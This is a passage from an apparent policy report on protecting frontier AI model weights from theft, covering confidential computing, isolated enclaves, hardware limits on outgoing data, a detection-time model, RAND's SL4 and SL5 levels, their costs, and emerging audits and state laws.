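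Confidential computing extends the idea to model weights. The weights stay encrypted in storage and in transit to the chip, which decrypts them only inside a protected area. Before it receives the weights, the chip proves cryptographically which software it is running. Someone who controls the rest of the server, such as a cloud provider's employee, should be unable to read them. Confidential computing would not have stopped Twitter's employees, whose access was part of their jobs.

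The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, although it was not ready for production in mid-2024. Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in March 2026. For example, Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a separate processor for part of their protection, and chipmakers' security claims exclude physical attacks. New hardware features take years to develop, so labs that want them by 2028 have to persuade chipmakers now to build them.

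Confidential computing also moves trust from the cloud provider to the chipmaker. This puts the chipmaker in a position much like Crypto AG's, because customers can test how a chip behaves but can't easily examine everything inside it. RAND therefore calls for formal verification of key hardware at SL5, meaning a mathematical proof that the design does what it should.

### Isolating the network

Isolation protected the SolarWinds customers who ran Orion on a network with no outside connection. It would not have worked for Vodafone or Microsoft, whose customers need to reach their services from anywhere.

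For the same reason, a lab can isolate only part of its work. Thiergart and colleagues propose an isolated network containing smaller "weight enclaves", where only programs that have passed testing and carry a valid signature can run. Each enclave has to fit inside one building. Researchers work from rooms without wireless devices and generally without windows, and a pair of interlocking doors at each entrance stops one person from following another in.

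The network still needs training data from outside. Under the draft, labs would hold all incoming material in a separate area until they have screened it for anything intended to corrupt a model. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that no current screening method is good enough against a sophisticated attacker.

### Limiting how fast data can leave

A limit on outgoing data slows theft because model weights are so large. Suppose a model's weights take up two terabytes and the servers that hold them can send out at most 10 megabytes a second in total. Even a thief who used the entire limit would need about 2.3 days to copy all the weights. Lowering the limit to 0.1 megabytes a second would increase this to 231 days. The delay would give the lab time to notice the theft and cut the connection.

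At a low enough limit, the stolen copy loses some of its value before it is complete. If effective compute kept growing 15-fold a year, the newest models after 231 days would have five to six times the effective compute of the stolen one.

The limit also restricts legitimate traffic. A token of English text is roughly four bytes, so 10 megabytes a second allows about 2.5 million tokens a second. That is plenty for a research team but could be too little for a service with hundreds of millions of users. The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought they would be extremely useful and cause little inconvenience, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely disrupt normal work.

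Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit, so that it holds even if every other defence fails. They suggest processing results inside the enclave to save capacity, and sending out only what people need, such as a model's answer without its reasoning. The design works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs. It also rules out sending large files between enclaves over a network, so staff would have to carry them on encrypted drives. This might make it impossible to train one model across several distant sites.

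Anthropic says it uses such limits, which in May 2025 it called "preliminary" and more experimental than its other measures. It said introducing them had forced it to learn how data moved out of its systems, which helped it detect problems. It hoped to lower them over time until copying the weights unnoticed would be very difficult. Limits on outgoing data were still among the ten controls it listed in August 2026, but it has not published how much data they allow out. Google DeepMind's recommendation of SL4 for some future models implies a limit enforced by hardware, but does not show that one is in place.

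These limits would have done little in the communications cases, because messages and account details take up little space. For the same reason, the limits protect weights much better than research ideas or customers' conversations.

### The race between copying and detection

Suppose a thief needs s days to copy the weights, and the lab takes D days on average to detect and stop a theft. If the risk of detection is the same every day, detection times follow an exponential distribution, and the chance that the lab stops the thief in time is

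1 − exp(−s/D)

With s = 30 and D = 300, the chance is 1 − exp(−0.1), or about 10%. If the lab cuts its average detection time to ten days, the chance rises to 1 − exp(−3), or about 95%. The table shows the same calculation for two terabytes of weights under different limits.

| Total limit on outgoing data | Time to copy 2 terabytes | Chance of stopping it if D = 300 days | If D = 60 days | If D = 10 days |
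|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 megabytes a second | 2.3 days | 0.8% | 4% | 21% |
| 0.77 megabytes a second | 30 days | 10% | 39% | 95% |
| 0.1 megabytes a second | 231 days | 54% | 98% | Over 99% |

A lab's chance of detecting a copy before it finishes depends only on the ratio of s to D, so making the copy take ten times longer helps exactly as much as detecting it ten times sooner. At 10 megabytes a second and D = 300, that chance is under 1%, but cutting both the transfer rate and D by a factor of ten would raise it to over 50%.

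The communications cases suggest much longer detection times than most of those in the table. They took six years on average to come to light, and at that value of D, a lab would have only about a 1% chance of stopping a 30-day copy. That estimate is probably too pessimistic for weights, because the thief has to move so much data that an alarm on unusual traffic could go off within hours, whereas nothing comparable would have revealed who owned Crypto AG.

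The exponential assumption is also a simplification, because a real alarm tends to go off quickly or not at all. If a lab would catch nine out of ten thefts on the first day and never notice the tenth, slowing the copying would not help it catch the tenth, and an average detection time would mean little.

D also has to include the time it takes someone to act. In the SolarWinds case, more than six months passed between the Justice Department's first suspicions and the discovery of the cause.

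A lab can measure its own detection time by staging thefts. RAND's SL4 tests include both automated and manual attempts to extract the weights. Nevo proposes that the NSA, the CIA and US Cyber Command attack important AI systems every three months, using zero-days and the login details of real employees. Exercises like these would give a lab a much better estimate of D than the communications cases can.

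### What SL4 and SL5 ask of a lab

RAND's levels are cumulative, so a lab at SL5 also has to do everything in the SL4 column.

| Area | SL4 | SL5 adds |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hardware limits on outgoing data; confidential computing | A completely isolated network, except for weights in production use |
| Encryption keys | Strong random keys | No alternative way to recover a lost key |
| People | Advanced insider-threat programme | Supervised access for everyone; personal protection for key staff |
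| Monitoring and testing | Hardware protection for logs; attempts to extract the weights | An active search for unknown flaws |
| Comparable US government standard | The strictest tier for unclassified cloud services | Protection equivalent to that for Top Secret compartmented information |
| Priorities | Preventing leaks comes before other goals | Security comes before keeping the service running |

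The rule on keys would remove the emergency access that some operations and legal staff now have. The lab would have to accept the risk of permanently losing data if something went wrong.

Estimates of the cost are rough. Nevo expects full-scale SL5 data centres to need tens of billions of dollars. In his February 2024 talk, Ladish guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget, and noted RAND's suggestion that the research alone might take five years. A much smaller share of Anthropic's employees, 5.2%, worked on security or related tasks in May 2025, though shares of staff and budget are different measures.

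SL5 would also slow research. Researchers often try out ideas by typing commands and looking at the results immediately, which they could not do inside a weight enclave because every program would first need testing and a signature. Thiergart and colleagues try to reduce the delay by letting AI models run experiments in confined systems elsewhere on the isolated network, where code does not have to pass the full human review. This approach would suit a lab whose AI models do most of the research better than one that relies on people.

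One way to limit the burden of SL5 is to prepare for it without adopting it yet. Nevo recommends developing the tools and buildings first, starting with small pilot sites that run models but do not train them. The government could then move a model into a secure site if it turned out to be dangerous. Waiting would avoid slowing current research, but the model would have weaker protection until the move, and someone might copy it before then.

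### Whether a lab can reach SL5 alone

Nevo thinks a highly secure AI data centre is unlikely without US government support. One reason is that a company bears only part of the harm if someone steals or alters its model. Another is that a lab that spends heavily on security may fall behind competitors that do not. Ladish thought commercial incentives might be enough for SL3, and for SL4 at some companies, but not for SL5.

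Governments also have abilities that companies lack. Thiergart and colleagues call their clearance system the strongest feasible private version of government vetting, and leave open whether it is enough. They note that a US programme for trusted chip manufacturing is open only to companies working on government contracts. However, security chiefs or senior security staff from both OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the draft, which suggests that the labs think at least some of it is worth pursuing themselves.

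Anthropic is working on part of the problem alone. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reports that by April 2026 it had started two "moonshot R&D" projects to look for unconventional ways to resist the best-resourced attackers. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, however, the company says it cannot commit to following its own recommendations for the industry unless other developers do too.

Those recommendations also stop short of SL5. For AI that can automate AI research, Anthropic recommends security that protects the weights even from teams backed by top-tier states, and says this would probably mean roughly SL4. The SL5 Task Force aims for SL5 at such a lab, and RAND's definitions support that aim if the lab becomes one of a leading state's few top-priority targets.

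Under Nevo's plan, the government would own the full-scale SL5 sites, and its intelligence agencies would test them. Those agencies include the CIA and the NSA, which owned Crypto AG and designed its weak machines. The sites might protect a lab much better against China but make secret access easier for the United States. A lab could reduce this risk by applying the two-person rule, the outgoing-data limit and the logs to government staff too.

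### Outside audits

Large AI companies made voluntary safety commitments under the White House accord of September 2026. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six of these companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies therefore have to choose auditors before they know what the auditors will measure, and it is still unclear how thoroughly the audits will cover model weights.

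US state laws are binding, but most of them rely on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they secure the weights of unreleased models. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but the theft of weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. A developer might therefore never have to report a theft by a government that quietly kept the copy.

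New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will give developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. That maximum is small compared with the cost of SL4.

Illinois law goes further by adding annual independent audits to the duty to protect weights. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require such audits of large developers, but they do not begin until 2028. Anthropic (2026) argued in a June policy proposal that governments should require frontier developers to work with external evaluators and disclose incidents.

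An auditor also needs a suitable standard, and the US government is still developing one. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) describes NIST's first draft, released that summer, which compares the threats to AI data centres with existing protections and makes basic recommendations. NIST's (2026) agenda for a July workshop lists separate talks on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3 and a framework from CAISI, the government's centre for AI standards.

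The failures at Juniper and Microsoft suggest that such a standard should cover key management and require auditors to test controls on working systems, not just read the policies. For weights, an auditor could try to copy a large dummy file out of the lab and record how long it takes anyone to respond.
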